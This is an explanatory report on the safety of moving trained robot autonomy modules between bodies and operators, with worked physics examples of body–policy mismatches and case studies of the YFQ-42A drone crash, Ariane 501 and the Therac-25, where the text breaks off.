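# Removable AI modules for robots: the safety of moving trained autonomy between machines and operators

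## What is a removable autonomy module, and what moves with it?

A removable autonomy module is a computer or software package that holds a robot's trained behaviour and controls what the robot does. An operator can remove it from one machine and install it on another. The body is the physical robot or vehicle, including its motors, sensors and any controllers its maker built in. These modules now run on robot dogs, humanoids, floor scrubbers and military vehicles, and the US Air Force wants exchangeable autonomy software for its uncrewed aircraft.

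Developers want removable autonomy modules because autonomy is expensive to write and there are many robot bodies to write it for. In *BrainPack for Unitree G1, Unitree Go2, and LimX Tron 1*, the project page for one such module, OpenMind counts more than 400 firms developing robots and complains that no hardware standards exist for swapping sensors, computers or power distribution between them. But developers train behaviour for a particular body, often a simulated one, and whether it stays safe on another depends on how well the two bodies match. An inspector who looked at only the module or only the robot could miss a mismatch.

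### One command, from sensor to motor

OpenMind's module, the BrainPack, mounts on the back of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. According to OpenMind's *Overview*, one service collects readings from a depth camera and a laser scanner (LiDAR), and a second uses them to build a map, locate the robot on it and plan a path, such as one across a room. A central program called OM1 then chooses the action. In OpenMind's starter example, software turns the camera picture into short text captions, and a language model converts the captions into commands for movement, speech and facial expression. A trained function that turns sensor readings into commands, as this chain does, is called a policy.

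The command itself can be a single line. One sample in OpenMind's *OM1*, the program's public code page, is `move(0.37, 0, 0)`. Suppose the three numbers stand for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Nothing in that line concerns legs. Unitree's own software has to convert it into angles for twelve joints, many times a second, while keeping the robot upright. Below that sits the low-level controller, the fast loop that turns each wanted angle into motor current. A common version computes the torque τ at a joint as

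τ = K_p (q* − q) − K_d q̇

where q* is the wanted angle, q the measured angle and q̇ the speed at which the joint is already turning. K_p sets how stiffly the joint pulls towards its target and K_d how strongly it damps the motion. With K_p at 40 newton-metres per radian, a joint at rest and 0.1 radians from its target gets 4 newton-metres. With K_p at 80 it gets 8, although the policy sent the same number both times.

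The BrainPack begins at its sensors and ends roughly at the `move` command. OpenMind assumes that the robot's maker supplies an interface that accepts such commands, follows motion trajectories, manages battery and heat, and calibrates the robot's sensors. The boundary is only approximate because the company also lists "low-level robot control" among the services inside the pack. This service probably just passes motion commands to Unitree's software, but an installer would need to confirm that to know which computer stops the legs when the cable comes loose.

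Other designs split the control chain at a lower level. EngineAI, a robot maker in Shenzhen, runs a fighting league in which every team uses the same humanoid, the T800. Its *Competition Rules* (2026) bar teams from competing with the official software, so each team's programs have to balance the robot, walk it and get it off the floor. The body presumably supplies only the motors, their drive electronics and the sensors. The level of the split matters for safety because a bad joint-level policy can throw a full-sized humanoid to the ground, whereas a wrong `move` command sends a robot dog the wrong way at a steady walk.

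### How a policy comes to fit a body

A policy is usually a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Engineers seldom train a walking policy from scratch on the real robot, because a robot controlled by random weights would keep falling over for a long time. Instead, they train the policy in a physics simulator, using a description of the robot's shape, joints, joint limits, mass, actuators and sensors. Together, these properties are the robot's embodiment.

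The simulator then advances in small steps. At each step the policy receives simulated sensor readings and issues a command, the simulator works out how the body moves, and a scoring rule returns a reward, perhaps for forward progress, minus something for wasted energy or a stumble. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights θ so as to increase the expected total

J(θ) = E [ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count a little less. This is reinforcement learning. The real robot appears nowhere in the formula, so if the simulated leg is lighter than the real one, the algorithm will find a gait for the lighter leg. To guard against this, developers vary the simulated masses, friction and delays from one trial to the next, hoping that the real machine falls somewhere within the range (domain randomisation). Whatever difference in performance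 is left over on the real machine is the sim-to-real gap.

The T800 league's entry procedure follows the same path. Teams start from recordings of skeletal movement, convert them to the T800's joints, and train policies that reproduce punches and kicks. They submit the policy and configuration files, which judges load into MuJoCo, a physics simulator, to check that the motion matches the team's video. Robustness counts for only 5 of the 65 points in the first assessment. If too many teams pass, a further review adds 15 points, out of 95, for getting up after a fall, recovering smoothly and coping with uneven ground. Passing only earns a team a trial on a physical T800, where EngineAI tests 32 teams and keeps 16. A team gets full marks if the robot returns from the floor to its fighting stance within three seconds, and none if it takes more than twenty.

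Training fits a policy to a type of robot, while calibration fits the software to one particular machine, using measured settings such as the angle of a camera or the reading a joint sensor gives when the joint is straight. These settings differ between two robots of the same model, and they change when a robot is repaired. If a camera sits two degrees off its recorded angle, the software will misplace an object five metres away by about 17 centimetres. People also call a policy "calibrated to a robot" when engineers have adjusted the simulator or the controller's gains to match measurements from real hardware, but those measurements may have come from a different unit than the one now running the policy.

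### What travels and what stays

| Item | Where it normally goes in a swap |
|---|---|
| Model weights | With the module, unless a remote server runs the model |
| Settings and written instructions to the model | With the module |
| Calibration files | Some with the module, some with the body |
| Maps and taught routes | With the module or in the vendor's cloud; good for one site only |
| Logs | With the module, in the vendor's cloud, or both |
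| Firmware and motor controllers | Stay on the body |
| Battery and heat management | Stay on the body |
| Emergency stop | Stays on the body |

The emergency stop stays because its whole purpose is to cut motor power, or apply the brakes, without going through the autonomy software.

Only some of the calibration data moves with the module. The lens measurements of a camera inside the module travel with it, and the joint offsets stay with the robot. But the camera's position relative to the robot's hips depends on the bracket, the bolts and how they were tightened. That measurement applies only to a particular pairing of module and robot, and someone has to repeat it each time the module is mounted.

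The module might not contain the model's weights. OM1 comes with ready-made connections to language models run by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others, and a BrainPack can use OpenMind's cloud for voice, spatial navigation and remote operation. A model provider could change how such a robot behaves without anyone touching it. An owner could also change its behaviour by rewriting the instructions in a configuration file, which OpenMind invites users to do.

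A robot's logs can also end up in different places. Brain Corp makes an operating system for commercial robots, and its *What are the top 5 data security and safety questions* (2026) lists the data its machines record, including position, speed, route schedules, battery use, firmware version and safety-related data. The company stores this data in its own cloud account, while the robot overwrites its local copy, oldest first. Anyone who buys such a robot second-hand and wants to know how it behaved last year would have to ask Brain Corp.

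### The forms now in use

OpenMind's *Introduction to the BrainPack* calls the module "plug-and-play" and "robot agnostic", and Robotics and Automation News described it similarly at the launch. However, the company's technical pages name only three robots: the Unitree Go2, the Unitree G1 humanoid and the LimX Tron 1. Full autonomy is available only on the two Unitree robots, and automatic docking to recharge works only on the Go2. If a robot's maker offers no suitable interface, OpenMind tells developers to create one using reinforcement learning and simulation, which is much of the work a plug-and-play module should save. The pack itself has also changed. OpenMind's earlier *Basic Introduction* includes battery power, which adds noticeable weight to a small legged robot, but the later description leaves it out.

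For vehicles, the usual form is a retrofit kit. The American company Overland AI sells SPARK, which combines sensors, a computer, communications and drive-by-wire equipment (electronic control of functions such as steering and braking), and runs the company's driving software, OverDrive. SPARK extends further into the machine than the BrainPack, down to the controls a driver would use. According to the company release in The Manila Times (2025), the computer fits in most vehicles, installation needs little modification, and a person can still drive by hand. The claim about fit concerns size, while how well OverDrive steers and brakes a vehicle depends on its mass, tyres and steering lag.

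Overland AI has put OverDrive on a prototype of the Marine Corps' remotely operated ROGUE Fires vehicle (ASDNews, 2026). In Defense Daily's *Overland AI To Use New SPARK Upfit Kit*, the company said it would use the kit on the Army's Infantry Squad Vehicle. *Overland AI Is the First Ground Autonomy Company* (Boots, Bonk and colleagues, 2026) announced a $20 million Marine Corps production award for autonomous ground vehicles. The Marines were satisfied enough to buy, which is some evidence of quality, but the award doesn't show how much performance carries over from one vehicle to the next.

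Brain Corp has by far the largest fleet of the four. The San Diego company doesn't build robots but licenses BrainOS to equipment makers, who install it in floor scrubbers and inventory scanners. It reports a total of more than 50,000 robots on six continents. Years ago, ASME's *Off-the-Shelf Brains for Self-Driving Robots* described BrainOS as a "drop-in operating system". Brain Corp says that manufacturers can change sensors or chassis without rewriting the core software, and that the software checks each decision against fixed physical and safety rules before the robot acts. The fleet is the best evidence here that one module can serve many bodies. However, these bodies are fairly similar wheeled machines that work on indoor floors, and their manufacturers designed or adapted them to take BrainOS.

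Brain Corp is also more careful about certification than its slogans suggest. In *Robots you can trust* (2025), it claims certification for the control system under UL 60730-1, a standard for automatic electrical controls. For the standards that cover a complete cleaning machine, it says only that BrainOS gives manufacturers what they need to comply. The controller's certificate can therefore move from machine to machine, but each complete machine design must be shown to comply. Brain Corp also says its safety functions meet SIL 2, a grade that caps the rate of dangerous failures. In 2025 it gave the range as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 per hour, which the underlying standard, IEC 61508, assigns to the weaker SIL 1. The company's 2026 figure, hourly reliability of at least 99.9999%, does agree with SIL 2.

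The T800 league reverses the arrangement by using one standard body with many modules. It opened on 16 July 2026 with 32 teams, according to Global Times' *Robots battle with punches, high kicks* (2026). VietNamNet's *Robot hình người tung cú đá vào đầu, hạ gục đối thủ* reported that the robot stands 1.73 metres tall, weighs about 75 kilograms and has built-in Intel and Nvidia computers. The module is therefore only software. In one bout a robot lost its head, along with the sensors in it, and kept punching under the control of the computers in its torso. The organisers presented this as proof of durability, but it also shows that a 75-kilogram machine can keep striking after losing part of its sight. A good fight is weak evidence of good autonomy, because EngineAI allows remote control.

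### New module, new body, new operator

People use "swap" for three different events, and each puts different evidence in doubt.

Replacing the autonomy module on a robot often requires only a software change. In March 2026, Brain Corp (2026) introduced software that lets Tennant's X-series floor cleaners generate and adjust their own routes, which staff previously had to teach them. The BrainPack also downloads new software over the network, and has a separate service that updates the updater. Such changes don't alter the motors, brakes or weight, so old measurements of them still hold, but the robot may no longer behave as it did in earlier observations.

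Moving the same module to a new body reverses this. The software may have years of good history, but all of it comes from other hardware. Moving a BrainPack from a two-legged G1 to a four-legged Go2 is a drastic case, and Google DeepMind has a similar ambition with Gemini Robotics 2. The T800 league provides a milder case. A team may register three robots for a match and replace one during a three-minute rest. The policy then has to work on another unit of the same model, which has its own joint offsets and wear.

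A robot can change operators without any change to its parts or code. When a supermarket sells its scrubber to a school, the machine may arrive with a map of the supermarket, and the school's staff have never seen it stop for a child. Support contracts complicate the handover. BSM Magazine's *Tennant Extends Robotics Effort with Brain Corp* described a division of work in which Tennant handles equipment design, sales and service, while Brain Corp develops the autonomy platform. The fighting league will also lead to changes of operator, since each of the last 16 teams receives a T800 to keep, and the same model is meant for logistics and hotels. A T800 that went from the cage to a hotel lobby with its kicking policy still installed would have a new operator but the same module and body.

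## Why can the same trained behaviour be safe on one robot and unsafe on another?

When an operator moves a module to another body, the policy's weights stay the same, but its commands now drive a different machine. Let x be the robot's state, meaning its position, joint angles and speeds, and let u be the command. The next state follows from the physics:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t; θ), where u_t = π(o_t)

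Here π is the policy, o is the sensor readings, and θ is the set of physical properties that differ between robots, such as mass and motor strength. Training tunes π for one θ or a range of them. On a new robot, the same π runs with that robot's properties, θ′.

A mismatch between policy and body can cause much more than one slightly wrong step, because the robot and policy form a feedback loop. A weaker leg leaves the body a little lower than in training. The sensors detect the lower position, the policy issues a different command, and that command also acts on the wrong body. Often the loop shrinks the error, much as a driver steers against a crosswind without knowing its strength. But if the correction is too late or too strong, the error grows. So nobody can certify a policy as safe without specifying the body it runs on.

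*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) defines an embodiment by its kinematics (how the links connect, the joint limits and the reach), its geometry (collision footprint, height, wheelbase or foot spacing), its actuation limits (speed, acceleration, torque and braking) and its dynamics envelope (stopping distance, steepest slope and highest step). The definition omits the camera's position and the computer's processing time, which also belong in θ because either can make a robot unsafe.

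### How far a robot travels before it stops

Take a wheeled robot moving at v = 1.5 metres per second when an obstacle comes into view. For a delay t the robot rolls on at full speed while the sensors, computer and brakes respond. It then slows at a constant rate a. The total distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

With a delay of 0.10 seconds and braking of 3 m/s², the robot travels 0.15 metres before it starts to slow and 0.375 metres while braking, or about 0.53 metres in total. If the module commands braking 0.7 metres from an obstacle, the robot stops about 17 centimetres short of it.

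Now put the module on a body with a delay of 0.25 seconds and braking of 1.5 m/s². The robot rolls 0.375 metres before the brakes act and needs another 0.75 metres to stop, 1.13 in all. It reaches the obstacle after only 0.325 metres of braking, at a speed of

√(1.5² − 2 × 1.5 × 0.325) ≈ 1.1 m/s

and with 57% of its original kinetic energy. Either change alone would also have caused a collision, since the longer delay brings the total to 0.75 metres and the weaker brakes bring it to 0.90. There need be no bug in the module and no fault in the brakes. The 0.7 metres was a fact about the old body, and a safety filter with the old braking figure would make the same mistake.

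Ordinary hardware and conditions can produce these differences. A heavy load or a wet floor weakens braking, and a slower computer or a wireless link adds delay. At about 1.1 m/s the second body stops within 0.7 metres, so the same policy could be safe on both machines with a different speed limit on each.

### Mass, balance and motor strength

With extra mass, the legs or wheels must push harder for the same acceleration, and mass on one side also twists the body. A 2.5 kg load sitting 7 centimetres off centre produces a steady torque of about 1.7 newton-metres, which the legs must resist at every step. In *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy via Decoupling Reaction Force Control* (2025), a four-legged robot with this load gradually veered left when its controller lacked the part that adapts to the load.

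Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, found the same with a learned policy on a real DeepRobotics Lite3, another quadruped. They had trained an ordinary walking policy in simulation with loads of up to 3 kg and with the centre of mass up to 3 centimetres to either side. When they strapped 2.5 kg to one side of the robot and commanded it to walk straight at 1 m/s, it leaned towards the load and went off course. When they loaded the robot's base instead, in half-kilogram steps, the same policy failed only at 6.5 kg, so it presumably managed 6 kg, twice the heaviest load in training. A payload limit in kilograms would therefore have missed the problem. On this robot's 5.6 kg torso, a 2.5 kg load 10 centimetres off centre shifts the centre of mass by about 3 centimetres, the edge of the training range.

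The robot description file that a simulator uses can also be inaccurate. *Whole-Body Inverse Dynamics MPC for Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2025) reports that a quadruped's description file placed the robot's centre of mass within a centimetre of its geometric centre, but measurements on the real robot showed that it was further back. The robot ran a controller that plans with a physics model, not a learned policy, but a simulator using the same file would have the same error.

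Motors differ in strength, friction and inertia (resistance to changes in speed). Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, measured these on several legged robots at ETH Zurich. A firmware feature that compensates for friction and uneven motor torque made one hip drive behave as if its inertia were about 50% higher, so a firmware update could change θ without any change to the hardware. In their tests, ANYmal, a 53 kg quadruped, reached about 4 m/s in simulation but only 3 m/s in reality, because its battery could supply at most 32 amperes. Two robots with identical motors but different batteries could therefore differ in top speed and in how well they recover from a stumble.

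Bjelonic's group could use one set of measured motor properties across different ANYmal units, with only small errors from wear and firmware. Moving a module between two well-maintained robots of the same model is a much smaller change than moving it between models.

### Delay and control rate

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines latency as the time from when a sensor takes a measurement to when the resulting command takes effect. It includes the time for sensing, estimating the robot's state, running the policy, sending the command and getting the motor to respond. Many simulators leave out part of this delay because they advance the physics only after the policy has returned an action. A network that needs 50 milliseconds to run therefore seems to take no time unless the developer adds the delay by hand.

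Delay harms fast corrections most. For a motion that repeats f times a second, a delay of τ seconds shifts the correction by 360·f·τ degrees of the cycle. If a robot sways at 5 Hz, 20 milliseconds of extra delay shifts the correction by 36 degrees, and a force meant to oppose the sway loses about a fifth of its damping effect. At 50 milliseconds the shift is 90 degrees and the force no longer damps the sway. Beyond that, it starts to add energy to the sway. At 1 Hz, 20 milliseconds shifts the correction by only 7 degrees, so a robot that moves slowly may show no problem.

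*Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) describes a flying robot that lands on its wheels. Its developers could not transfer the learned policy to the real robot until they added a 20-millisecond sensor delay and a model of the motors to the simulation. They reported the two changes together, so the effect of the delay alone is unknown.

In *Homeward* (2026), robot arm policies lost 15 to 48 percentage points of success when they acted on sensor readings a quarter of a second old, because the arm repeated movements it had already made. When the arm instead held still for that quarter of a second after each query, the success rates of policies using the paper's correction method changed by between −3.7 and +1.2 points. Pausing works well for an arm over a table, but a humanoid in the middle of a stride can't pause, and neither can the wheeled robot approaching its obstacle.

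A lower control rate adds to the delay. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a humanoid whose policy sets new joint targets 50 times a second while its joint controllers run 500 times a second, so each target lasts ten controller cycles. If a new computer can produce only 25 targets a second, each target is used for 40 milliseconds instead of 20 and is, on average, 10 milliseconds older. Irregular timing may be worse than slow timing, because a policy can learn during training to allow for a fixed delay but can't easily learn to allow for one that keeps changing.

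### Joints, geometry and the camera

Joint limits matter because a policy may rely on a movement that the new robot can't make. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), researchers cut the range of a real quadruped's front right leg joints to 30% while it was walking. With the policy that had no adaptation mechanism, the robot typically soon lost its balance and fell. This sudden change is harsher than moving a module to another robot, because an installer can compare the joint limits before the move.

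Robots of similar weight can still differ in geometry. ANYmal and Tytan, another of the ETH robots, both weigh a little over 52 kg, but Tytan's thigh and shank have a combined length of 77 cm, compared with 68 cm for ANYmal. With the leg straight, the same joint angles would put Tytan's foot 9 cm further from the hip, so a policy that places ANYmal's foot just above the floor would drive Tytan's into it. Outer shape matters too, because a planner configured for a narrow body can steer a wider one into door frames.

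If a camera is mounted 2 degrees off, the resulting position error grows with distance. At 3 metres it is about 10 centimetres (3 × tan 2°), which could be enough to make a robot hit a table leg it would otherwise have missed.

*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how camera position affects learned policies on a real Franka arm. With the camera in its normal position, the policy π0 succeeded in 63.3% of attempts at household tasks such as wiping a table. With the camera swung 5, 10 and 15 degrees around the robot's base, success fell to 53.3%, 39.3% and 16.0%. These figures overstate the effect of a slightly twisted bracket, because the camera moved along an arc rather than just turning in place, and at a distance of one metre a 15-degree arc is 26 centimetres long. Newer policies may also cope better. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action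 Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulation a successor, π0.5, performed no worse when the camera moved by up to 5 centimetres and 5 degrees.

### Units, frames and gains

A robot's interface may accept a number but interpret it in the wrong units. If a policy outputs a joint angle of 30 in degrees and the new robot interprets it as radians, the joint will run to its stop, which is easy to notice. If a policy outputs 0.5 in radians and the robot interprets it as degrees, the joint will barely move. Unit errors in the controller's settings are harder to spot. Bjelonic and colleagues warn that a simulator with gains in non-standard units can still reproduce recorded motion, but it stops matching the real robot once someone changes the gains.

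A coordinate frame is the point and set of directions from which software measures positions. A real arm usually measures from its own base. If a technician puts the base back 5 centimetres to the left of where it stood during training, the arm's commands must aim 5 centimetres further right to reach the same objects, yet the picture from a camera across the room barely changes. Li, Han and colleagues show that a popular benchmark called LIBERO hides much of this problem because it measures positions from a fixed point in the simulated room, so a target stays correct even when the robot moves. When they moved the base by up to 10 centimetres and 15 degrees, the success rate of the model π0.5 fell by 10.5 percentage points in LIBERO's own frame and by 22 points when the simulated robot had to measure from its base. A vendor who tested a module only in LIBERO's own frame could therefore understate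 the loss without meaning to.

The controller gains K_p (stiffness) and K_d (damping) vary widely between robots. Bjelonic and colleagues used a K_p of 60 on Tytan, 85 on ANYmal and 4 on Minimal, a quadruped of about 4 kg. They used a K_d of 2 on Tytan and 0.6 on ANYmal. If someone moved a policy from Tytan to ANYmal without changing ANYmal's gains, the joints would pull 40% harder towards each target than Tytan's, with less than a third of the controller damping, although the two robots weigh almost the same.

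### The module's own weight and heat

A removable module also changes the body it controls. A 2.5 kg pack bolted on off centre is the same load that made the Lite3 lean and veer. A pack mounted high on the back raises the centre of mass, which makes the robot easier to tip under hard braking. The developer should include the pack's weight in the simulation, but the right position for that weight depends on the bracket, which depends on the robot.

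The module's computer also draws power and turns nearly all of it into heat. In figures from Bjelonic and colleagues, ANYmal used 556 watts on average over a long run, and about 39% of that, or roughly 220 watts, went to electronics such as sensors and computers. A hot computer may slow its processor to prevent damage, and the policy then takes longer to run. Heat also changes the friction and electrical resistance of motors. Direct measurements of how a module's heat affects a learned controller are hard to find, so the size of this effect is a guess. There is better evidence that added weight increases power use, and therefore heat. In simulations for *TACT-ful* (2026), raising the load on a humanoid's pelvis from 15 to 20 kg increased a standard policy's power use from 277 to 320 watts. Its success on rough ground fell only from 38% to about 35%, so counting falls would have shown almost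 no difference between the two loads.

### Why a bench test misses some mismatches

A bench test is normally a short check in a workshop, with no load and at low speed, often with the robot on a stand. It finds any mismatch that stops the robot immediately, but other mismatches appear only under load, at speed or in rare states. Most of the items above can take either form, depending largely on how big the error is.

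| Mismatch | When it shows at once | When it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mass and balance | The robot can't stand up | It veers with a load on one side |
| Motor strength and friction | A joint never reaches its target | Torque runs out in a stumble |
| Delay and control rate | The robot shakes while standing | It stops too late at full speed |
| Joint limits and geometry | A leg hits its stop at start-up | A foot catches on a high step |
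| Camera position | The gripper misses everything | Only distant objects are out of place |
| Units and frames | A joint jumps to a wild angle | The arm misses after someone moves its base |
| Controller gains | The legs sag or jerk | The robot oscillates when the policy reacts to noise |
| Module weight and heat | The robot tips over | The computer slows after an hour in the sun |

A mismatch between a policy and a robot can go unnoticed in one test and appear in another. Bjelonic and colleagues trained one policy for the ANYmal robot from its description file alone, without a model of its motors. With this policy, the real robot could turn on the spot fairly quickly, at 2 radians per second, and a technician who tested only turning might have approved it. When told to walk forwards at 1 m/s, the robot went out of control within about three seconds, and a crane had to catch it.

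Part of the reason is that a robot on a stand carries no weight. Leaving friction aside, a joint with inertia I and natural damping d moves according to

I q̈ + d q̇ = K_p (q* − q) − K_d q̇

If a joint's inertia I, damping d, and control gains K_p and K_d all double, the twos cancel and the joint moves exactly as before. So you can't tell from a leg swinging in the air whether its joints are twice as heavy and twice as strong as the simulated ones. Once the foot touches the floor, the equation includes an outside force that hasn't doubled, so the real and simulated legs behave differently.

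Low speed hides other errors. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) gives the relative gap between a real motor and a simulated one as

ΔP(s) = (I_sim s + D) / (J_real s + d_real) − 1

where I_sim and D are the simulated inertia and damping, J_real and d_real are the real ones, and s grows with the frequency of the motion. Suppose the damping is right but the real inertia is twice the simulated value. For very slow motion the gap is zero. For very fast motion it approaches −50%, so the real joint responds half as much as the simulated one. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) reports a matching pattern in a measured leg motor, where damping mainly affected the response at low frequencies and inertia the response at high ones. The stopping calculation behaves similarly, because braking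 distance grows with the square of speed. At 0.5 m/s, the body with the long delay and weak brakes stops in 21 centimetres and passes a 0.7-metre test easily.

Tests that use smooth commands can also miss instability. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, tried many combinations of controller gains on a real Franka arm. With stiff, heavily damped gains, the simulator matched the arm's response to smooth test motions more than ten times better than with other gains, yet those same gains gave the worst transfer from simulation. The controller was stable under smooth commands, but the arm began to oscillate rapidly when the learned policy issued the commands. Across all the gains, this happened in 21.8% of runs with the policy at 100 Hz and in 5.0% at 10 Hz. Each policy ran with the gains it had trained with, so this was close to the best case. A policy would probably do worse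 on an arm with different gains, although Bronars and colleagues didn't test that.

Feedback can also hide a mismatch until the robot has no strength left to correct it. In *HLO-AMP* (2026), a robot with no measurement of a box's weight picked up and carried a 7 kg box in two trials out of three. It needed several attempts at lifting, sometimes dropped the box and recovered, and pushed some joints past their effort limits. For anyone planning to use the robot near people, the torque record is more useful than a pass-or-fail record of two successes, because it shows that the robot had no strength in reserve.

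Rare states are the hardest to catch because a test may never produce them. Yang and colleagues released their Lite3 from a platform 20 centimetres high, and the ordinary policy, which had trained only on flat ground, fell in all three trials. Watching the robot walk across a workshop floor would not have revealed this problem. If a state that causes a new pairing of module and robot to fail comes up once in a hundred runs, twenty test runs have an 82% chance of missing it.

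## Have mismatches between control software and hardware caused accidents?

Mismatches between control software and the machine running it destroyed a rocket in 1996 and a military drone in April 2026. In the 1980s, a software error in a radiotherapy machine killed patients, although an older machine's hardware had made the same error harmless. None of these machines ran a learned policy or a removable module, but they are still the best cases to learn from because somebody established what went wrong, which is rarely true of videos of robots misbehaving.

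### The YFQ-42A drone, April 2026

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that General Atomics builds for the US Air Force, which wants drones to fly alongside its crewed fighters. David Alexander, president of the company's aeronautical business, described the autopilot to Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, as a non-linear inversion design. An autopilot of this kind starts from the motion it has to produce and solves the equations of flight backwards to find the control-surface movement. For pitch, meaning nose up or down, a simplified version is

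I α = M + B δ, so δ = (I α − M) / B

where α is the wanted pitch acceleration, I is the aircraft's resistance to pitching, M is the turning moment already acting on it, and B is the extra moment from each degree δ of control-surface movement. Both I and M depend on how heavy the aircraft is and where its weight sits, so an error in either figure goes straight into the command. B grows roughly with the square of airspeed, which means that the surfaces must move much further just after take-off than in fast flight. Alexander said that the limits protecting the aircraft also have to be scaled with speed, and that this "gets really complicated".

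General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the accident to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity" but gives no figures, so the software either used the wrong values for the aircraft or handled the right ones incorrectly. The aircraft was one of several prototypes close to the production design, and the type had first flown in August 2025.

According to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), the aircraft crashed after taking off from a company airport in the California desert at about 1 p.m. on 6 April. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The company and the Air Force reviewed the crash together and changed the software. Flights resumed just over six weeks after the crash, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*.

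The autopilot was new and part of the aircraft itself. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) distinguishes it from the mission autonomy software that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing, which chooses manoeuvres and passes them to the autopilot. None of the published accounts describes the autopilot as a swapped module or a learned policy, so the crash shouldn't be treated as evidence against either.

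This case shows that a good record on other aircraft is weak evidence that a new aircraft's autopilot is safe. Alexander told Trimble that the company's standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours, all on long-endurance aircraft that don't manoeuvre hard. The new fighter autopilot had flown about 43 times. Even a fault that crashed one flight in fifty would have a 42% chance of causing no crash in that many flights.

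The check needed to catch the error depends on its source, and the joint review does not seem to have published a report. If somebody had loaded the wrong weight or balance, a technician could have found the mistake by weighing the aircraft and comparing the result with the autopilot's settings. If the software had miscalculated from correct settings, engineers would have had to run the real autopilot against a simulated aircraft over the full range of weights, balances and take-off speeds. General Atomics must have simulated many take-offs before the first flight, so perhaps its simulated aircraft contained the same error as the autopilot.

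Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages fighter programmes for the Air Force, told Defense One that the episode supports accepting risk in testing to avoid it in operations. His argument is reasonable, since a crash in an empty desert does far less harm than one beside a crewed fighter. But engineers can often find a weight-and-balance error on the ground, so the argument works better for faults that only flight can reveal.

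### Ariane 5 flight 501, June 1996

The first flight of the European Ariane 5 rocket is much better documented, because an independent board published its findings within seven weeks. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss of the rocket to its inertial reference system, which measures its attitude and motion. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, with practically the same design and software as the one on Ariane 4.

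One value in the software, the horizontal bias, depended on how fast the rocket was moving sideways. The program converted this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected four but left three unprotected, including horizontal bias, to keep the computer below 80% of its maximum workload. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4.

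The conversion failed on Ariane 5 because the rocket accelerated harder at first and followed a different path from Ariane 4, so its horizontal speed built up five times as fast. For illustration, suppose the value had peaked at 8,000 on Ariane 4, about a quarter of the 16-bit limit of 32,767. On Ariane 5 it would have reached 40,000, which is too large to convert.

It failed 36.7 seconds after the start of the main engine's ignition sequence. The backup unit hit the overflow first and shut itself down, as its specification required for any software exception, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight measurements. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the airflow and began to break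 up, which set off its self-destruct system.

The designers had included a backup unit to guard against random hardware faults, but it didn't help because both units ran the same code on the same rocket and reached the same limit. For the same reason, a spare autonomy module with an identical policy won't protect a robot whose body doesn't fit the policy.

The calculation that failed wasn't needed. It aligned the unit before launch, and on earlier Ariane rockets it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They used that feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board presumes that people thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

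The board concluded that a ground test would have exposed the failure. The test could have fed the unit simulated accelerometer signals for Ariane 5's planned flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. Nobody ran it because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier rigorously tested the unit under physical conditions harsher than those expected on Ariane 5, but did not test it for the rocket's trajectory.

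The project could also have found the problem in its simulations of complete flights. It originally planned to use the real inertial units in these simulations, but in 1992 it replaced them with software stand-ins, partly because the units counted as already qualified and partly for technical reasons, such as the limited precision of the test signals. The board accepted the technical reasons but still thought the decision risky, since previous use on Ariane 4 couldn't validate the unit for a different rocket. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the real trajectory and reproduced the whole chain of events.

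The board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limits. Comparing such a declaration with Ariane 5's planned trajectory might have been enough to catch the mismatch. In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA promised action on all the board's recommendations, including switching off the alignment function after lift-off and testing the unit's electronics with real trajectories.

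The board attributes the loss of Ariane 5 to specification and design errors in the software, but the accident also involved a mismatch between the software and the rocket. The same bug had flown on Ariane 4 without causing this failure, because that rocket never moved fast enough sideways in its first 40 seconds to trigger it. The earlier flights were therefore evidence about the software only at Ariane 4's speeds.

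### The Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated tumours with beams of electrons or X-rays. Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, which gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. The standard account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), draws on lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner could get little detail about how AECL developed the software, and Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation.

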